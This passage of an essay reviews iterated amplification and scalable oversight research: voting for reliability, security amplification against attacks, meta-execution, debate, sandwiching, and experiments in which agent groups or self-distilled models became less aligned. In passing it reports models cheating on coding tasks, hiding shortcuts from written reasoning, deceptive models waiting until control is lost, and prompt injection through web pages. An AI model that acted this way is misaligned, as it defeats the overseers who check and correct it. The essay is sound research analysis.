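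Developers have since mostly dropped it. A fixed program split the novels, and today's agents choose their own subtasks under general instructions. Speed is an obvious reason, since a person who spent one minute on each of 3,000 calls would need 50 hours for a single run. H' would have removed that delay, but pretrained models could already split tasks when prompted, so developers had little reason to train H'.

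### Reliability amplification

Even a careful H fails occasionally. Christiano supposed, for example, that he might feel an urge to destroy everything on one day in a million. Reliability amplification means combining several copies that are each probably well-behaved into a group that misbehaves less often than any one of them.

Suppose each call to a model fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. Ten calls that must all succeed then fail with probability

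1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

A majority vote among three calls fails only if at least two of them do, with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

| Arrangement | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One call | 1% |
| Ten calls that must all succeed | 9.6% |
| Majority vote of three independent calls | 0.03% |
| Ten steps, each decided by such a vote | 0.3% |
| Majority vote of three calls that always fail on the same input | 1% |

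Errors at different steps of a run are rarely independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that this makes long tasks fail exponentially more often than the simple sum suggests. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that the simple sum understated the reliability of agents in a simulated household. For a given error rate at each step, we should expect the household result, because errors that cluster in some runs leave other runs without errors. If each of ten calls failed 1% of the time and they always failed together, the whole task would also fail only 1% of the time.

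The error rate can also rise during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Larger models tended to make fewer errors per step, but none was perfect on any non-trivial task, so better models still need error correction.

Ordinary voting also needs a single right answer for the copies to agree on. Three sound analyses of a transit plan will differ, and if there are 99 different good answers and one bad one, counting identical answers cannot identify the bad one. Christiano therefore proposed that three copies discuss the question, each suggest an action, and then each approve any suggestions they find acceptable. The system picks at random among the suggestions with the most approvals.

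If each copy fails 1% of the time, exactly one of the three copies is bad about 2.9% of the time. If the two good copies can't recognise the bad suggestion, the system picks it a third of the time, and the overall failure rate stays at 1%. If they recognise it in half of these cases, the rate falls to about 0.5%. Repeating the procedure could lower it further.

Christiano saw several weaknesses in this scheme. A bad copy much smarter than the others could persuade them. Discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the question. On a task with many steps, the group may adopt a plan that only one copy fully understands, and if that copy later fails, the others can't continue. To avoid this, the copies would have to build a shared understanding of the plan as they worked. He expected splitting tasks to raise ability and lower reliability, and reliability amplification to do the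 reverse. He hoped alternating the two would improve both ability and reliability.

### A million steps without an error

In 2025, researchers again used this kind of error correction, this time to improve capability. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models of the time, working alone, could rarely solve the puzzle with more than six disks (63 moves).

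Their system, MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. It gives the model the rules, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, since both are signs of a confused model.
4. It collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. The next call starts from the position in the winning answer.

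Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree with each other. An answer that wins by a lead of k votes is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 99%, a lead of three gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on roughly one move in 1,000 when its replies were short, so a lead of three was enough, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

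The method depends on splitting the task very finely. Votes count together only if they match exactly, and two calls that each made 1,000 moves would almost never both be right. By the paper's formula, calls of that length would cost more than 10,000 times as much as single-move calls if each move were 99% accurate.

Meyerson and colleagues also had to deal with errors that copies share. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two separate runs of the model never erred on the same position. But in the full solution, a few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. For harder cases, the researchers suggest rewording the prompt, much as Christiano had suggested asking H about random variants of a question.

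The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Under the given strategy, each position has one correct next move, and each prompt contains all the information needed to find it, so no copy has a plan that the others lack. The researchers also supplied the strategy, although they report promising early results on long multiplication with a version in which models propose and vote on how to split the problem. The experiment tested only whether voting removes accidental errors. It would not have caught copies that all had the same bad motive, because they would have voted the same way.

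Meyerson and colleagues do see a safety benefit. An agent with a narrow task and a limited view is easier to confine and audit, and several agents working independently on each step would find it harder to collude. Christiano had hoped for something similar, but their paper cites no work on amplification or factored cognition.

Other research on long tasks also favours correcting errors early. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that catching the first error matters more than making errors rarer, because an agent can't see its own mistake and so can't recover from it. MAKER's vote catches the error before the next call can build on it. Without a vote, somebody has to find the error in a record of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the best model located only 11% of such errors.

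### Security amplification

Voting doesn't protect against an input that misleads every copy. If ten copies of H read the same clever argument for sabotage, all ten may be persuaded. Christiano called such inputs attacks, and included threats and strange phrases that happen to make people behave badly. He treated defending against them as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to combine copies into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour, and wanted each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty.

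His argument uses a measure of how complex a question is:

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

Here μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random would produce Q. A question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let a be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person.
2. The group splits every question of complexity a or more into simpler parts, and keeps splitting until all the parts are below a.
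3. No member then receives an attack, so any attack on the group must be more complex than a.
4. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack.

The second step requires subquestions to reveal little about the questions they came from. A subquestion about when an event happened could come from thousands of different questions, so it is simple in Christiano's sense. By his estimate, if every question has 16 subquestions, nobody must be able to guess the original question from a subquestion with more than a one-in-32 chance of being right. He was sure this definition of complexity was not final and expected a better one to replace it.

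An attack might survive every round of review if its argument persuades H, persuades H again when H reviews an outline of why it was persuasive, and so on at every level. Christiano could not construct a plausible example that was also plainly wrong, and he was unsure whether such an argument should count as an attack.

### Messages of about ten words

This argument works only if the simplest questions are safe, so Christiano limited what H can read. In high-bandwidth oversight, H has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a question and can read as much as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, H can only receive messages from a limited set and passes anything larger along unread.

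Christiano felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible messages and unsafe with 10³⁰. A limit of 10⁸ allows any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about ten words of ordinary English, which is more predictable. People could search a set of this size for attacks. Ten people who each tried one message every 30 seconds would get through about two million in a working year, and Christiano guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people trying messages at random.

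Ought's judges could read far more than this at a time, so its trials tested whether people can work with narrow context, but not whether context this narrow protects them.

The limit greatly restricts what H can do. With only 10⁸ possible messages, someone could in principle write down H's response to each and replace H with the list. Low-bandwidth oversight can therefore do a task only if copies of that list could do it. H can no longer translate a sentence from French by reading it, because no copy sees the whole sentence, and after enough rounds the system may be left with only the instruction to consult a dictionary. People also cannot split the task of telling two similar faces apart into questions, because they cannot explain how they do it.

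Christiano accepted these losses, provided that the system could still learn to use outside sources safely, including human translators. But low-bandwidth oversight also means that the model has to follow reasoning people have already made explicit, rather than learn human reasoning from examples, even on philosophical questions where nobody knows how to make that reasoning explicit.

Today's agents also keep contexts small, but to save money and avoid confusion. A sub-agent may read a long web page and report back in free text. Instructions hidden in the page can influence the sub-agent, and its report can pass them on. Shortening a context can even remove protection. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that an agent's compressed record may omit safety rules from the start of a task, because a rule that has not come up looks irrelevant until the agent breaks it.

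### Meta-execution

Meta-execution was Christiano's method for working on questions that no copy reads in full. Suppose a bus company writes to the city with an offer. H starts with a short message such as "What should the city reply to letter [1] from company [2]?", in which the numbers are pointers. H can then do four things:

- open a pointer and read the message behind it, which may contain further pointers;
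- start a new copy;
- send a copy a message, with pointers in it if needed, and read the reply;
- finish with an answer.

Each operation uses part of a fixed budget, which H divides among the copies it consults. Nobody can change a message after writing it, so a pointer always leads to the same text.

Suppose the letter contains a phrase that makes H behave badly, so that a copy would fail if it read the letter. In meta-execution, one copy sees only that the letter has paragraphs [3], [4] and [5], and asks another whether [4] names a price. The second copy sees [4] only as a list of sentences, and the splitting continues until each copy holds a single word and answers questions about it. The company could still try to get the copies to write the dangerous phrase themselves, but that would be harder, especially if the copies vary their wording at random. The copies could examine an argument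 in the same way, by asking whether [8] follows from [6] and [7].

Christiano tried the method in a small programming project and became more optimistic, but in 2016 he was still unsure whether meta-execution could work at all while preserving alignment. He later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution clearly could not achieve security amplification on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. Another researcher asked him for a fully worked example and found the reply much less detailed than they had hoped.

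Recursive language models reinvented part of this with their variables, but only to get around the context window. The models they call read whole chunks of raw text, and nothing prevents an attack from fitting inside a chunk.

### Corrigibility

Christiano also wanted the whole tree to remain corrigible. Otherwise it might work towards its own guess about what people want and leave them no chance to correct it.

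A split that looks harmless can cause this. H might ask one copy what residents want from their buses and another which plan would best provide that. Both may answer honestly, but the plan will be optimised for the first copy's guess, including any mistakes in it. Christiano used a split like this to show how a tree could become incorrigible by accident. He concluded that common sense would not be enough and H would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem. A more cautious H might ask which options the planner has overlooked and which decisions the planner would want to make personally.

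Training on scores encourages a risky way of splitting up a task, because an agent will often score well if it first works out what the grader rewards and then finds the best way to provide it. Neither RAO nor SERA checks whether a person could still correct the system partway through.

### Adversarial training of the distilled model

Security amplification can at best remove weaknesses that come from H. Distillation can add new ones, which may appear only on rare questions. In adversarial training, a person or another model searches for questions that expose these weaknesses, the team judges X's answers, and X trains on the cases where it failed.

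Some situations cannot be staged convincingly. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only after seeing proof that people have lost control of it, which nobody can produce in advance. Hubinger therefore paired amplification with relaxed adversarial training, in which the searcher only has to describe a situation. The overseer then estimates whether X would misbehave in it, using tools for inspecting X's internal workings.

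Developers kept the ordinary version of adversarial training, in which they search for prompts that get a model to help with something forbidden and train it to refuse. Jan Leike, while at OpenAI, listed adversarial training and testing among the core parts of the company's alignment plans. The method probably survived because machine-learning researchers were already studying inputs that cause models to make mistakes, and because users attack chatbots every day. Developers rarely need a team stronger than the model for this work, since a reviewer can recognise a recipe for a weapon unaided, though they would need such a team to recognise a subtly bad transit plan.

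### Why the ideas fell silent

Wei Dai later asked why people rarely discussed security amplification and meta-execution any more, having found one passing mention on the forum LessWrong in three years. He wondered whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, had found it too hard, or were too few to cover everything. One reader replied that these approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which would not necessarily behave well as a whole. This repeats the objection about the clerks, and it explains that reader's doubts more than why the field rarely discussed the approaches.

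One possible explanation is that the mechanisms are too burdensome. Low-bandwidth oversight removes abilities that customers pay for and requires solving hard philosophical problems before training begins. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answers to some objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. Small messages, for example, protect H by removing much of the human judgement that the model was supposed to learn. But the burden doesn't explain everything. MAKER used over three million calls on a puzzle that a short program can solve, so researchers will accept a great deal of repetition when it makes a model more capable.

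The other explanation is that researchers postponed the mechanisms because weaker models did not yet require them. GPT-3 struggled with nested arithmetic and was unlikely to corrupt a careful reader with an argument. Christiano later regretted working on decomposition with GPT-3 because it was too early, and Leike said that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

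Christiano had reasons for moving on besides timing. In his answer to *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that’s being pursued?*, he still called amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but he now thought that the models' ability limits how large a tree of subquestions can usefully become. A large argument can contain a flaw that even the model that wrote it can't locate, so checking the parts may not expose it. He also thought that people might be unable to learn some of what a model knows by asking it questions. These limits led him to imitative generalization, which searches for written background knowledge that would help people make good predictions, then trains a model to imitate people who have that knowledge.

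Low-bandwidth oversight would make any model less useful, weak or strong, and this explains what became of it better than the weakness of early models does. That weakness is the better explanation for why so few people worked on attacks and hidden motives. It was a good reason to wait in 2020, but it hardly applies to agents that act on web pages written by strangers, or to models that leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning, as one did in Google's training run.

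## Whether gains in capability test the alignment claim

Today's AI systems lack most of Christiano's safeguards, yet they do a great deal of useful work and usually do what their users ask. This makes the following argument tempting:

1. Today's systems amplify and distil.
2. They have become far more capable.
3. They still mostly behave well.
4. So amplification preserves alignment.

The second premise is true. In 2018, X learned to find distances in a network of 64 points, and by late 2026 a mathematician had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The other two premises are weaker, and the conclusion would not follow even if all three were true.

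### Systems with nobody in H's place

Today's systems amplify and distil only in a loose sense. Agents call copies of themselves, and developers train models on the results of long reasoning, but no method described so far met all five conditions, and nearly all lacked human judgement about how to split a question and combine the answers. Christiano's inductive argument requires that judgement in every round, because the team is supposed to get its good intentions from the person who leads it. If no person leads the team, its good behaviour can't show that a leader's intentions were preserved through training.

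Deep Cogito offered only benchmark scores as evidence, and these don't settle the matter either. A benchmark compares a model's answers with an answer key, so two models with very different aims can get the same score.

Good behaviour can also decline while capability holds steady. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had models act as their own teachers. The teacher saw a short, harmless remark that the student did not see, and the student learned to answer as the teacher would. The updated student then became the next teacher. On a standard safety test, a Qwen3 model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to a peak of 97%, and a Phi-4 model's rose from 26% to 94%. Both models did as well as before at mathematics and following instructions, so a developer tracking only those scores would have missed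 the decline in safety.

The researchers suspect that the remark slightly changes how a model begins its answers, and that each round enlarges the change. Self-teaching with randomly generated harmless questions had no such effect. But within the Qwen3 family, larger models changed more than smaller ones.

### Other reasons for good behaviour

Developers also fine-tune models on ideal responses, train them on human feedback and teach them to refuse forbidden requests. That training, rather than the rounds of self-improvement, could explain all of the good behaviour. Separating the two effects would require running the same self-improvement loop with and without that training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the loop without further safety training, and the effect of the earlier safety training wore off.

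People can also vouch only for behaviour they can judge. Testers caught Claude Opus 4.7 cheating on coding tasks because they knew the tasks were impossible. But if a model writes a transit plan to suit what its reviewers like to read, nobody will count that as misbehaviour. The argument therefore assumes people can still check the work.

### Whether people can still check the work

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task, or train it to do so, without expert advice. Experts score the result only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then judge it. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in when models outperform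 the best experts, except that there will then be no experts who outperform the model to score the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind. They simplified it by having people only chat with the model, and by using tests with known answers in place of experts. One test had specialized exam questions, and the other gave people five minutes to read a story of about 5,000 words and answer questions about it.

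| Who answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model's help | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, by published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the results cover only four people per test. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each group, who did so well alone that the model could add little. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do for a transit plan. Even on the 84 exam questions where people's combined vote was most confident, it was wrong 19% of the time.

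In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model on an exam question were less likely to get it right. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting an error, but it no longer beats the model once the model knows everything the person knows.

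Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that few could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People got 55% right alone and 71% with a model's help. If they had always accepted the model's original answer, they would have got 75%. Reading arguments for both answers first did not improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

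Google DeepMind had more success by giving people only the cases where they could help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. When people voted on the 280 sentences the checker was least sure about, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when they also saw the evidence the checker had found, but not its verdict. Showing them its reasoning and verdict as well led them to repeat its mistakes. Once the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the verdict and the checker's confidence made them less accurate.

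These studies all use questions with known answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is closer to the transit problem because it studies people who want a piece of software but can't fully specify or check it. It measures success by how close non-experts come to the result expert supervision would achieve.

The evidence on debate is mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. But the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes this handicap from its own comparison. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked to resolve their differences instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised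 results by 6.3% with the weakest judges and lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use.

Iterated amplification also needs oversight to succeed many times in a row. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They had models play four games as overseer and overseen system, and used the results to calculate the chance that every step in the chain succeeds. They set the final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a lead with which a chess player would win about ten games in eleven. The chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, and it fell further for stronger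 systems. The games are artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to real oversight.

### What gains in capability do test

Capability results test whether hard tasks can be split and whether copies of a model working together do better than one copy alone, which are both part of the amplification premise. If copies never did better together, the question of alignment would not arise.

Evidence that decomposition improves capability varies by task. Delegation greatly helped Gandhi and colleagues' agent on hard crafting tasks, but working recursively made GPT-5.1 much worse at tax calculations. Neither result measures whether the system still pursued the aims of the person who set the task.

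### Well-behaved models in groups

Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also tested whether groups of agents behave as well as single agents built from the same model, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Each of the 12 tasks set business success against ethics. In ten of them, the group was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on real enforcement cases, including one about discriminatory lending. In the other two, the group wrote software to recommend news or to decide which patients to treat for sepsis.

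With Claude Opus 4.1, groups of agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the researchers judged ethics by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters who did not know who had written each proposal gave the groups an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained after the researchers excluded them.

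The groups had some of the same problems as the transport office full of clerks. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored them. When some agents objected, the others stopped emailing them. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and groups became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. A group of models therefore does not always behave as well as its members would alone, but training the members better can sometimes fix this. H's team might also do better than these groups, because H would write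 the subquestions and could act on an objection.

Discussion can also change a group's moral judgements. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups were more willing to accept harming one person directly to help more people, but their judgements did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. Some philosophers would consider this shift an improvement, but it means a team's values can differ from those of every copy in it. Groups of people shift in the same direction, so even perfect copies of H might not preserve H's judgement.

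### An overseer that makes mistakes

Distillation might correct a team's mistakes or make them worse. *Prize for probable problems* lists ways Christiano's scheme could fail, including errors that amplification itself enlarges and that researchers can't easily control.

In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn asked when amplification raises the failure rate, when it lowers it, and whether the method always needs a separate step to make it more reliable. Christiano provided funding and advice. Möhn started from the 2018 code, which William Saunders had adapted, and made the overseer fail some of the time. In February 2020 he reported in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* that X became more reliable than the overseer it learned from, which was H' working with X's help.

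This is probably because occasional random mistakes do not form a pattern that X can learn. If the overseer usually answers that σ^5(1) is 5 and sometimes gives another number, 5 is still the best prediction. But if the overseer gets the same kind of question wrong every time, X will learn the mistake. Möhn drew few conclusions, since his model and tasks were tiny and his own errors had made some results useless. He left alignment research later that year, with the project unfinished.

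Misalignment can be harder to remove than random mistakes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passed from a teacher model to a student even when the teacher only scored text the student had written. This is evidence against the hope that a developer could distil a misaligned model's abilities without its motives.

### Why these failures do not refute the proposal

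These failures also don't refute Christiano, because the tests left out safeguards he proposed. Nobody reviewed the models' answers between rounds of self-teaching, and no person led the groups in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The results refute the claim that the loop alone preserves alignment, but Christiano proposed the safeguards because he expected the loop to fail without them.

However, if supporters can blame every failure on a missing safeguard, no result will count against the proposal, so they need to state in advance which safeguards a fair test must include.

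### Human feedback with extra steps

Google DeepMind uses the term amplified oversight for methods in which AI helps people supervise systems that may surpass them. Some critics regard amplified oversight as ordinary human feedback with extra steps that make it harder to tell whether the method works. They argue that human feedback already fails, because users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers and the training doesn't make models care about what people want. They also expect each generation of models to be no better aligned than the model that judges it, and probably worse.

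Defenders reply that human feedback works on current models, and that the extra steps change what it rewards. In a debate, for example, the second model can point out a subtle flaw that the judge would have missed, so the first model loses by hiding it. In some forms of debate, honesty is provably a winning strategy if the models are capable enough, although training may not lead real models to it. Defenders also think that alignment could improve from one generation to the next, because a more capable model can find more situations where its successor would misbehave.

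### An experiment on the whole loop

An experiment could find out which side is right about successive generations by planting a known fault in a model and following it through several rounds:

1. **Plant:** researchers train a model to make one kind of mistake in 1% of its answers, such as leaving maintenance out of a cost estimate. H does not know what the mistake is.
2. **Amplify:** H splits harder questions, copies of the model answer the parts, and H combines the answers.
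3. **Distil:** a new model learns to give the combined answers directly.
4. **Measure:** a program counts the mistake in answers to new questions, from both the team and the new model.
5. **Repeat:** the new model takes the old one's place, for five rounds in all.

If each round multiplies the rate of the mistake by a constant g, the rate after n rounds is

1% × gⁿ

After five rounds, the mistake appears in 7.6% of answers with g = 1.5 and in 0.03% with g = 0.5. At the lower rate, the researchers would need about 32,000 answers to find ten mistakes. They should also compare every model with the original one. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for models that improve themselves, measures change this way so that differences between individual rounds do not hide a long-term drift.

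Amplification and distillation both affect g. Suppose that H combines answers from three copies, each wrong 1% of the time, and that a mistake in any answer spoils the result. If the copies err independently and H catches nothing, the error rate rises to almost 3%. To keep g below 1, H's review and the distillation step must together remove more than two-thirds of these mistakes.

The researchers would need to test both faults that appear at random in 1% of answers and faults that appear every time on a particular 1% of questions. Möhn's result suggests that distillation can reduce the random faults, but the consistent ones would probably remain. A comparison run without H would show how much the person contributes, and another with Christiano's safeguards would show whether they help. The model would also have to become better than H at the task, because otherwise H could check everything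 unaided. Experts could then score the final answers, as in sandwiching.

A planted mistake is still much simpler than a hidden aim. A deceptive model might answer well in all five rounds and misbehave only later, so a g below 1 would show that the loop can repair ordinary faults, but not that it can remove deception. A g above 1 with every agreed safeguard in place would be strong evidence against the induction.
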